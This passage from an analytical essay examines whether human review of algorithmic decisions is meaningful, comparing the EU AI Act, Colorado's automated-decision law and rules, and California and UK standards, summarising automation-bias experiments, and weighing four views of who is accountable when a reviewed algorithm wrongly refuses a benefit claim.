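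HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual Medicare Advantage requests, including which contractor handled them, and fix whatever causes so many first decisions to be overturned on appeal. It also asked CMS to find out why insurers' denial rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 per cent. CMS did not explicitly agree or disagree with the recommendations specific to nursing facilities. CMS could use the request data to identify contractors whose refusals are usually overturned, but it would also need the reviewers' quotas and targets to find out why.

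## Laws that test whether human review is real

The American health insurance laws specify who must sign a refusal, but not how closely that person must examine the case. Some broader laws try to define what counts as a review. The European Union regulates the conditions in which reviewers will work, while Colorado requires an organisation to produce evidence about a decision it has already made.

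### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and public services. The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. In the invented employment office, the software firm is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

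Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, interpreting its output and overriding it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

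Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. The adviser with four minutes for each job-seeker has authority and may well have had training, but whether he has the "necessary support" is open to interpretation.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act's division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Only the provider has an explicit duty to make reviewers aware of the bias, but the deployer causes the heavy workloads and poor training that contribute to it. The software firm can put a warning on the adviser's screen but can't reduce his caseload. They therefore argue that courts should read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers share the duty. That reading seems sensible, though the Act doesn't state it.

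They also expect some providers to treat a written warning as enough, though a warning about discrimination had little effect in the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and lenders.

The Act mentions over-reliance but not algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this could be a choice to protect human autonomy, even if people then reject some good recommendations. The omission could also encourage providers to design systems that make reviewers too sceptical. Deployers and the people whose cases were wrongly decided would bear the consequences. This risk is real, because most of the American bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

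Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the high-risk list from these duties. A provider can conclude from its own assessment that a system poses no significant risk, for instance because it isn't meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority checks this conclusion before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that reviewers can over-rely even on a tool that is only meant to support them, and that Article 14 no longer applies once the provider has classified the tool as not high-risk. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals, so the employment office's score would remain high-risk.

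An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The technical standard that should give providers more detail about oversight is also late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that early in the year it was still a confidential working draft, due to be finished in the last quarter.

### Whose standard of fairness binds the reviewer

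Under Article 14, oversight has to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so a reviewer needs a standard of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues to show that there can be many such standards. The provider of a hiring system states that each group's selection rate will be at least 80 per cent of the most successful group's. From ten men and ten women, the system selects four men and three women for interviews. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which fails the provider's test, but the employer may still consider the selection fair.

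The provider's test is also very crude with so few applicants. Eighty per cent of four is 3.2, so the system passes only if it selects a fourth woman, and a difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that the provider's measure doesn't bind the reviewer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead. By the same reasoning, she shouldn't follow her employer's idea of fairness where it conflicts with that law. She then knows which standard comes first but has no test she can apply herself, because EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. A recruiter would have to guess how a court would judge seven interview invitations.

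In practice, the reviewer will probably follow whoever writes her instructions. The volunteers interviewed after the Commission's experiment generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. If the reviewer sees one applicant at a time, someone else has to calculate the selection rates.

Disagreement about the right outcome also makes automation bias hard to prove, since a court would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. A single decision rarely proves bias, because the reviewer may have agreed with the software for good reasons. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers were told about automation bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. They add that, given the SCHUFA judgment, an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions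 under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Colorado's presumption that a score mattered

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, applies to software that "materially influences" important decisions about people in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. To count as a material influence, the software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options.

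Suppose the woman from the employment office pays for the bookkeeping course herself and applies to an accounting firm in Denver. The firm's software gives her 48 points out of 100. The hiring manager looks at the score, reads her CV, interviews her and turns her down. He says the interview decided it, and she has no way to show otherwise.

Rules that the state's Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026 put the burden of proof on the firm. Matt Staney, who writes a recruitment newsletter, quotes them in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026). On his account, the rules presume that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. The manager saw the 48, so the presumption applies.

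The firm can rebut it with evidence about the manager's review. According to Staney, the rules list several kinds:

- he independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the score
- he had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- he had the authority and the expertise to make his own assessment
- the employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the software's output.

The rules include a hiring example much like this one. A manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their scores. The presumption still applies, but the employer can probably rebut it if the manager can provide evidence of his review. If he simply hires the top-ranked candidate, the employer has no evidence to rebut it.

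The last item on the list could give managers a reason to reject a few recommendations for show, if any inconsistent decision in a company's files helped its case. The item makes more sense if only the disputed decision counts, because a manager who hires someone the software ranked last has plainly not followed it.

The wording on this point seems to have changed. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the August draft applied the presumption only if the output was consistent with the final outcome. The passages Staney quotes don't include this condition. In them, disagreement with the software counts as evidence for the employer, so the employer would have to record it.

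An employer can't easily avoid the law by hiding the scores and giving the manager a shortlist. The presumption as Staney quotes it may not apply in that case, but under the statute, narrowing the options counts as a way of affecting the outcome.

#### What follows if the employer can't rebut it

The presumption bears only on whether the statute covers the software's use, not on whether the firm discriminated or made the wrong decision. If the law applies, the firm must have told the woman, at least by a prominent public notice, that it uses such software. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain in plain language what part the software played. She can then have incorrect personal data corrected, though not the score itself, and ask for "meaningful human review".

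The statute requires the person who conducts this second review to be trained for it and to have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available, which for a job might mean the work samples rather than a summary of them. She must also know the software's limitations and the main factors behind its output, and she must not default to that output. Staney reports that the firm has 10 days to confirm a request and 45 days to complete the review, and that AI may not assist in it.

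If the firm rebuts the presumption, and nothing else shows a material influence, the woman gets none of this, so a careful first review removes her right to a second one. GDPR Article 22 works similarly, but in the Austrian dispute neither side had evidence of what advisers did. In Colorado, a lack of evidence would count against the employer.

A company must provide the second review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (National Law Review, 2026) lists factors the rules treat as relevant, including the possible harm to the consumer, the cost and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review as commercially unreasonable must support its decision with specific evidence.

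The staff time needed for human review depends heavily on how many people request it. If an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year and 2 per cent of them request a review that takes half an hour, it needs 100 hours of staff time. If half of them ask, it needs 2,500 hours. For a large company, 100 hours would be a weak excuse for not offering reviews. A regulator might be persuaded by 2,500, although the company could also reduce that figure by using software to reject fewer people.

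#### Who is outside the law

The list of covered fields includes essential government services, but many public reviewers seem to fall outside the statute. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the department stated in October that the law does not apply to state and local governments, though it encouraged them to comply voluntarily. A county in Colorado could therefore use a child-welfare score without meeting these duties. Mondaq also reports a general exemption for organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. These usually include health insurers, so the statute may do little for patients in disputes like the one over nH Predict.

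Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Staney notes that a company has 60 days to correct a violation and that the woman would have no new right to sue. Enforcement may also start late, because xAI, an AI company, has challenged the law in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an injunction, and the state cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court decides such a motion. The rules become final 20 days after publication.

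### California and the United Kingdom

California's privacy regulations, approved in September 2025 according to White & Case's *CPPA finalizes rules on ADMT, risk assessments, and cybersecurity audits requirements*, have a higher threshold. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Duane Morris, a law firm, describes a similar standard for appeals, in which the reviewer must analyse the output alongside other relevant information and may revise the decision.

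Suppose a recruiter reads every application carefully and gives the software's score about a third of the weight. California's rules on automated decisions wouldn't apply, because she is involved in the decision. Colorado's probably would, because that looks like much more than a trivial factor. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, complained about this difference and asked Colorado to narrow its definition, warning that the broad wording could disrupt routine employment decisions.

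CCIA is right that Colorado's law will cover many more ordinary decisions. But a higher threshold would also exclude decisions by most of the reviewers discussed here, who usually see more than the score and have the authority to reject it. Applicants would be told about the software mainly when nobody had reviewed their case properly, and they can't tell whether anyone did.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as fully automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The test excludes a purely formal signature, but it is much less specific than Colorado's list, and an employer couldn't tell from the Act alone whether five minutes with a file was enough.

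### Whether reviewers notice errors

All these laws assume that a suitable person in suitable conditions will notice when the software is wrong. Three recent experiments give some reason to doubt it.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. An AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Some of that fall would have occurred even with good oversight, because the physicians were losing useful advice.

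If the AI was wrong every time in the last stage, every correct answer there was an override, so the physicians rejected its advice in more than half of the cases. That is better than blind agreement. But few of them recognised that the system itself had broken down, and reporting that could help all later patients, whereas correcting a diagnosis helps only one. Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when the researchers asked directly.

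One group of physicians had to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, and this didn't help them. In the last stage, they were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Designers often recommend this method, and it would seem to solve the problem of the Austrian adviser who sees "group C" before he meets the client. With so few participants, the result is weak evidence that the method does harm, but it doesn't support a law that would rely on it.

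The study tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, and 38 per cent of participants were still in training. Real software also rarely fails so suddenly. Even so, Neely doubts that a credit officer or claims assessor who approves fifty outputs a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment.

#### Errors that need understanding

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler task in a much larger experiment. In it, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant checked ten figures with the original table on the same screen, and the researchers measured performance on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

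The share of errors people caught depended on the kind of error. They caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. One figure was correct, but recognising this required knowing two ways of measuring emissions from electricity, and only 21 per cent of participants got it right.

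This supports the requirements for training and expertise in the AI Act and Colorado's rules. A reviewer who doesn't know the subject can compare two numbers, but she will miss a mistake in what the numbers mean. Professionals would probably have done better than these workers, who had only a short tutorial.

The experiment also varied how much work it took to disagree. Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The extra work led them to accept more errors, but also to reject fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68 against 66 per cent) and no different once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was small or because people were already trying.

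Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This finding is a correlation, and fewer than half of the participants answered the questions about their attitudes. Sceptics may also differ from other people in ways the study didn't measure, so the finding alone isn't a strong reason for an employer to pick them as reviewers.

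#### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

A recommendation can change which mistakes a reviewer makes even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose two benefits officers each decide 100 claims, of which 50 are valid. The first refuses 14 valid claims and approves 6 invalid ones, while the second refuses 6 valid claims and approves 14 invalid ones. Both are right 80 times, but the first demands more evidence before approving a claim.

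Psychologists measure that demand with the formula

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of valid claims that an officer approves and *F* is the share of invalid ones. *Z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. The first officer has *H* = 0.72 and *F* = 0.12, which gives a threshold of about 0.3. The second has *H* = 0.88 and *F* = 0.28, which gives about −0.3.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) applied this measure to 290 people solving word puzzles. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a particular theme connected some of them. One group worked alone. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Of these three, one received only the recommendation, one also received an explanation, and one also received a tool for exploring alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence but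 received no recommendation.

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people who received only a recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower than people working alone, so they needed less evidence to say the theme was there. The threshold was 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploring tool. The group without recommendations kept about the same threshold as people working alone. It was also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the group that received only a recommendation.

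The result makes Colorado's presumption look reasonable, because a score may change whom a hiring manager rejects even if he studies other evidence and is as accurate as before. The evidence that rebuts the presumption is also imperfect, since notes from a long interview don't show how much proof he required after seeing a score of 48. Colorado requires reviewers to know the main factors behind an output, but the result suggests some caution about this, as the group that received explanations had the largest shift.

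The puzzles had no consequences for anyone, and the shift might be smaller in familiar work. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but their participants were members of the public, some of whom knew more about the task than others.

The physicians could listen to the heart sounds and the online workers could read the tables, but access to this primary evidence didn't guarantee that they would notice a mistake. Access probably still helps, as it seems to have helped Allegheny County's screeners. Requiring reviewers to consider such evidence seems more likely to work than reminding them about automation bias, at least if they understand the evidence.

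### What an organisation has to prove

The laws differ in the evidence they call for and in how much they leave to the reviewer's own judgement.

| Law | What the organisation needs to show | What the reviewer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider built a system that people can oversee effectively, and the deployer appointed competent, trained people with authority and support | Whether an output is wrong or unfair, and whether to override it |
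| Colorado, first decision | To rebut the presumption, that someone with time, authority and expertise examined substantial information besides the score | How much the other information counts |
| Colorado, review on request | That a trained person considered the primary evidence and did not default to the output, or that a review was not commercially reasonable | Whether the first decision should stand |
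| California | To stay outside the rules, that someone understood the output, analysed it with other information and could change the decision | How much weight to give the output |
| United Kingdom | To avoid the rules on fully automated decisions, that human involvement was meaningful | How to examine the case |

An employer could assemble much of the evidence of compliance with the AI Act before its reviewers see any applicants. It could have a good training course and a clear policy on overrides, and its recruiters could still accept every recommendation. Colorado's rules are more demanding because they concern what a particular person did in each decision. Yet a manager could satisfy them by spending an hour writing notes and still miss the same errors the physicians did.

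Neely proposes a more direct test, in which the organisation mixes known errors into the reviewers' work and counts how many they catch. An insurer could insert 50 wrong refusals a month and correct any that its doctors missed before they reached a patient. Catching 45 would be good evidence that the doctors were examining the files, but catching only 10 would not, even if they all had training certificates. Laux and Ruschemeier likewise suggest that testing for automation bias could become the "gold standard" under the AI Act, though they expect lawmakers to find it too expensive to require for every high-risk system.

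Companies have another reason to avoid testing their reviewers. A bad result would be a written record that the reviewers miss most errors, and a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer might obtain it. Testing will therefore probably be most common where managers already expect good results, unless regulators require it or treat its absence as evidence against the company.

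## Who should decide and who should answer

A law can guarantee a reviewer time, training and authority without settling whether she should use them against her own agency's policy, or who is to blame if she never does. Writers on law and politics defend at least four positions on these questions, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ.

A school cook applies for housing benefit, which the law grants to people who earn less than €18,000 a year. Her school pays her €1,700 a month for ten months and nothing over the summer, so she earns €17,000 and qualifies. The benefit agency's software multiplies her latest monthly wage by twelve, gets €20,400 and recommends a refusal. An official who has 80 files to finish that day, or six minutes for each, confirms it. The school's letter about the ten months is on page 14 of the file, and the official doesn't read that far. By the time the cook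 wins her appeal, she has lost her flat.

The legislature set the €18,000 limit but never discussed how to estimate a year's income. A software firm chose the multiplication and warned in its manual that the result was too high for seasonal workers. The agency's director read the warning and bought the software anyway, because it would clear a backlog.

### One policy for every applicant

Some people hold that a strategic decision-maker with a democratic mandate should prevail over its reviewers, who should apply its policy to everyone in the same way. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes the appeal of this view without adopting it. Discretion makes citizens depend on the judgement and morality of unelected officials, who may be biased or arbitrary. Algorithms offer the prospect of decisions that don't depend on which official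 handles the case.

Lipsky's observation that officials' separate decisions add up to a policy strengthens the argument, because nobody voted for that policy. If 300 officials each treat the €18,000 limit a little differently, voters can't find out what the limit is in practice, let alone change it. An official who thinks the limit is too low can tell the legislature, but she shouldn't quietly raise it for the applicants whose cases she handles.

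This doesn't commit the reviewer to obeying the software, because the policy is the yearly limit and the software misapplies it. Correcting the cook's income would have carried out the legislature's decision. But if the cook really earned €18,500, the reviewer would have to refuse her.

But a mandate may cover very little of what the software does. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, separates administrative errors, such as bad calibration or poorly chosen data, from political ones, in which nobody with the authority to do so has decided how to weigh one value against another. The director accepted more wrongful refusals of seasonal workers in return for faster decisions, and no elected person authorised that trade-off, so multiplying by twelve was a political error even though it looks like an administrative one. Santoro is mainly concerned with systems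 that set their own intermediate goals, but a single multiplication can create the same problem. Residents will complain about the choice to their elected representatives, who never saw it.

The goals may also be unjust. Whoever picks an algorithm's objective has power over people who had no part in picking it. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) partly credits this line of thought to Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe (2021), citing their point that AI systems can shape the terms on which people gain access and opportunity. In one of Ji's examples, a system turns need into a predicted cost. If the benefit agency ranked applicants that way, officials who followed the ranking consistently would always disadvantage people whose needs cost little to ignore.

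Defenders of a single policy can reply that a weak mandate is a reason to get a stronger one. Officials have no mandate of their own, so giving them the choice doesn't make it more democratic. Santoro wants legislatures to set basic limits on such systems, agencies to turn these into rules for each use, and suppliers to show how their product follows the rules before they win a contract. For instance, a legislature could require anyone selling an income estimate to test it on seasonal workers first.

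That is a good answer when the public would reject a goal once it saw it, but it fails if a majority knowingly supports an unjust one. Suppose the legislature voted to exclude seasonal workers from housing benefit. On this view, the official should refuse the cook's claim and then protest or resign. Many people will think that is too little when the cook is about to lose her home.

### Attention to the individual applicant

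Defenders of discretion start with the applicant. Green cites Reuben Binns's argument that individual justice requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. A rule sorts people by the features its author anticipated, and whoever wrote the benefit software hadn't allowed for schools that pay for ten months of the year.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe a similar case in medicine. Software that calculates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion if needed. That assumption is sensible for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows this should adjust the estimate.

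Better data would solve both problems, since a designer could add a box for months of pay and another for transfusions. The argument for discretion is stronger where more data would not help. Suppose a second applicant earned €18,400 because she worked extra shifts to pay for her son's funeral. Everyone agrees on the figures, but it is still unclear whether a benefit meant to keep people housed should count that money. According to Green, the political theorist Bernardo Zacka defends the discretion of front-line officials partly because public policies contain vague and conflicting goals, and someone has to work out what they require in a particular situation.

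This claim is narrower than a right to have a person decide everything. An official who checks an applicant's date of birth herself, for example, does not make the decision more just.

Critics answer that an official who disregards the shifts one applicant missed for a funeral may count them against another who is less sympathetic. Crootof and colleagues warn that if tailoring becomes the default, a system loses the fairness of treating like cases alike. It also loses accuracy whenever the person doing the tailoring is wrong, as bail judges often were in the study by Angelova and colleagues. The public also has little control over these decisions. Nobody appeals against a favour, and applicants who are refused can appeal but rarely learn that another official would have approved them.

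An agency can limit discretion without abolishing it, and Green notes that many existing mechanisms do this. If officials record why they made an exception, it becomes something like a precedent. For example, if they make an exception for an applicant who worked overtime to pay for a funeral, the next applicant in that position can cite the decision, and a legislature that dislikes such exceptions can forbid them.

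A defender might worry less about arbitrary officials in such an agency than about hurried ones. The agency would have to ask for reasons for refusals as well as for exceptions, and allow much more than six minutes for difficult files, so that the paperwork doesn't discourage exceptions.

### A reviewer who takes the blame

On a more suspicious view, organisations often keep a reviewer because she protects them. Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the moral and legal responsibility when an automated system as a whole fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She and Tim Hwang had earlier written of a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an incident even if she had no real ability to prevent it. Crootof and colleagues distinguish the two by purpose. Both absorb liability, but a moral crumple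 zone does so to protect something else, and that protection extends to the people who designed, bought or deployed the system.

One of their examples is the US Navy destroyer *John McCain*, which collided with another ship in August 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed several safeguards. Control of the steering then passed from one station to another, and the notice on the screen was too small for either helmsman to spot. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

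Green finds the same pattern in government. After Detroit's police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation. The chief himself admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they had put such an inaccurate tool into use.

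Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress the reviewer's discretion, and seven require her involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms well, but Green thinks most of the evidence is against this. If Green is right, the reviewer's presence reassures the public about a system she can't correct, and the blame for its errors shifts from the agency's leaders to her. An agency can also make conflicting claims about its algorithm, as Green says Austria's employment service did when it presented its own as both objective and only a second opinion.

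The Wisconsin Supreme Court ran into a similar difficulty in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that is not allowed to change any is useless.

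Better reviewers would not fully resolve Green's concerns either. If they corrected every mistake, it would be harder to argue that an agency shouldn't use the system at all, for example because it expands surveillance.

#### Justification and public review

Green therefore proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in two stages that both come before an agency may use an algorithm for important decisions.

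In the first stage, the agency justifies its plan in writing. It has to show that the use shouldn't be banned outright. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show the algorithm can be trusted.

| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
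| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | Only people decide |

If people and software are to work together, the agency also needs evidence that this improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the tool, and monitoring its use after it goes live. Unless the agency can prove otherwise, everyone should assume its reviewers won't be effective.

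In the second stage, the agency publishes its report, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts. Since 2018, city departments there have needed the council's approval before using surveillance technology, and the approval comes only after a public report and an open meeting. Green suggests that state and federal agencies use the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them.

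The benefit agency's director would have had to test whether six minutes was long enough for officials to catch the software's mistakes. A tenants' association could have asked about seasonal workers before the agency refused any of them.

But institutions fail too. A council may approve a report that few of its members understand. Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that technical disclosure tends to give more power to experts from private companies than to citizens or officials. Political bodies may also hear objections and go ahead anyway. When the European Commission was drafting the AI Act, 62 organisations asked it to prohibit certain uses of AI. Green notes that the Commission's proposal allowed most of these uses and labelled them "high-risk".

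No report can foresee every unusual case, so somebody has to handle the ones it misses. Crootof and colleagues describe what happened in Michigan when nobody did. The state's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS accuse people of fraud, send questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and start taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have been different to begin with, and 44 per cent is still a terrible error rate, but the figures suggest that the reviewers did some good.

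Green says that reviewers should keep some accountability, depending on whether the algorithm was suitable for the task and whether anyone could reasonably expect them to catch its errors. He doesn't ask for their removal. Michigan's system would presumably have failed the first stage with or without reviewers. Even if a council is careless, a public approval at least leaves a record of who voted for the software and what they knew about it, whereas the cook has only a refusal with an official's name at the bottom.

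### Several people who each owe an answer

A fourth group of writers doubts that any one person, whether reviewer or leader, should be mainly accountable. They look at the relations between designers, managers, reviewers and the people affected.

Crootof and colleagues begin by asking what the person in the loop is for. They list nine roles, and one reviewer may fill several at once.

| Role | What the benefit official would be there to do |
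|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt the result to unusual circumstances or counter bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the software when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give the applicant reasons |
| Dignitary | Show respect by having a person deal with her |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has done something about the risks |
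| Friction | Slow the process down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that software might otherwise replace |
| Interface | Enter data and pass on results |

These roles need different powers. To correct the cook's income, the official must be able to change the result. To explain the refusal, she must know how the software reached it, but she needn't be able to change it. To absorb blame, she only has to be there. If an agency says she is there to correct errors but allows her six minutes a file, she can do little more than absorb blame. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend, so that others can check whether the reviewer is equipped for it. They add that professionals sometimes claim to be correcting errors when they are defending their jobs.

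Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on reviewers' relationships with each other, with developers and with the people they decide about. A precise-looking score may discourage a professional from consulting a colleague. In the cook's case, a colleague might have known how schools pay their kitchen staff. If officials had also spoken regularly with the software firm, the first complaint from a seasonal worker could have led to a new formula. Banks is more interested in preventing harm than in assigning blame. The essay draws on studies of professional expertise, not on a test of whether such contacts catch more errors.

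#### Answering without being at fault

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) separates answerability from blame. Its example is a researcher whose AI agent handles her correspondence. She sets the agent's rules and priorities in advance, because checking every message would defeat the purpose of using it. If the agent spends weeks declining a student's requests for supervision, the student is entitled to demand reasons from her. She may be able to justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it, or she may have an excuse, such as a gap in her instructions that she couldn't have been expected to notice. She is open to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

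They also hold that she owes an answer even if she did everything her role required. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees. On his account, people answer for harm that reflects their judgement, and someone who couldn't have foreseen a harm had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, when she set the rules, and that this is enough to make her answerable, though not blameworthy.

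Their account is about people who instruct an AI agent, so it doesn't apply directly to officials who review single cases. It fits the agency's director better, because he also set the terms in advance for thousands of decisions he would never see.

Baum and colleagues argue that holding one party more responsible doesn't make the others less responsible. The person who sets the rules and the firm that built the system can both be fully answerable for the same harm, so an apology from the software firm wouldn't reduce what the director owes the cook.

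The cook might reasonably ask how this helps her. If everyone owes her an answer and everyone has an excuse, she gets four apologies and still has no flat. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that they leave compensation and legal liability unsettled. They also set aside cases in which several parties direct several systems, and large public agencies may well work this way.

Still, owing a separate answer is different from sharing a penalty. The director can't end the inquiry by pointing to the official's signature, because he has to give his own account, and a court or ombudsman can compare the two. If he says that officials examined every file, her record of 80 files a day contradicts him. The law can also require the agency to compensate the cook at once and let it recover part of the money from the software firm later, so that the cook needn't wait for the others to finish arguing. A legislature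 has to create a forum with the power to punish anyone, because the relational view can't supply one by itself.

### Legitimacy, control and reasons

Much of the disagreement is about whether the strategic decision-maker is legitimate. Suppose the legislature had openly voted for the multiplication by twelve, to save the cost of checking wages. Defenders of a single policy would tell the official to refuse the cook, while defenders of discretion would still want room for an exception. Green would have trouble objecting to the vote, since democratic approval is his second stage, but he could still say that the estimate had failed the first. Under Baum and colleagues' approach, whoever set the rule would probably still owe the cook an explanation, however large the majority.

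Views also differ on whether a reviewer must have had control to be blamed. Crootof and colleagues think it may be fair to hold a reviewer responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. The benefit official had the power, and the information was in the file, but she didn't have the time. If the letter had been on the first page, she would have had little excuse on any of these views.

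Separating answerability from blame removes some of this conflict, because the official can owe the cook an explanation without deserving punishment. An official who says "I had six minutes and did not reach your letter" has not justified the refusal, but has given valuable evidence against the person who set the caseload. Officials will stop giving such answers if the agency disciplines them for it.

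To whom a reviewer owes reasons depends on her job. If her job is to apply a democratic policy, she owes them mainly to her superiors, who answer to the legislature. If it is to do justice in the individual case, she owes them to the applicant. Green puts more weight on what leaders owe the public before the first decision is made. Ji complains that research on oversight usually concentrates on the professional and neglects whether the person affected has a chance to understand and question the decision.

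Reasons given to the applicant can also mislead her. One popular method is to tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. The cook's letter might say that she would have qualified with a monthly wage below €1,500. The software would have approved her at that wage, but the letter could lead her to give up hours to get a benefit she was already entitled to. Pamuk argues that such explanations help people get what they want but also give the state more power over how they live, because people learn what to do without learning whether the system's reasons are any good.

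Pamuk thinks governments should justify the whole system to the public, by standards set by the political process. The agency would have to say how often it wrongly refuses seasonal workers and why that rate is acceptable. This would help the public judge the director. The cook also needs someone to tell her how the agency arrived at €20,400, because otherwise she can't see that the figure is wrong.

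### Who answers for the refusal

All four positions would hold the director to account for the cook's refusal, though for different failures.

| Position | Who answers, and for what |
|---|---|
| A single democratic policy | The director, for buying software that didn't apply the legislature's yearly limit. The official, for refusing someone whose file showed that she met it. |
| Individual justice | The official, for deciding without reading the cook's file. The director, for a caseload that made reading it nearly impossible. |
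| Institutional oversight | The director, for using the software despite the warning and without testing whether officials could catch its errors. The software firm, for supplying an estimate it knew to be faulty. The official only to a small extent. |
| Accountability across relations | Each for their own part: the firm for the formula, the director for the purchase and the caseload, the official for the unread letter. Each owes the cook an answer. |

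They would also ask for different remedies. Defenders of a single policy would correct the formula and might leave the caseload alone. Defenders of discretion would insist on more time for each case even after the formula was corrected, because the next unusual applicant's circumstances will differ from the school cook's. Green would suspend the software until the agency had justified it and the public had approved it. Banks would want ways for officials, developers and applicants to tell each other about such mistakes.

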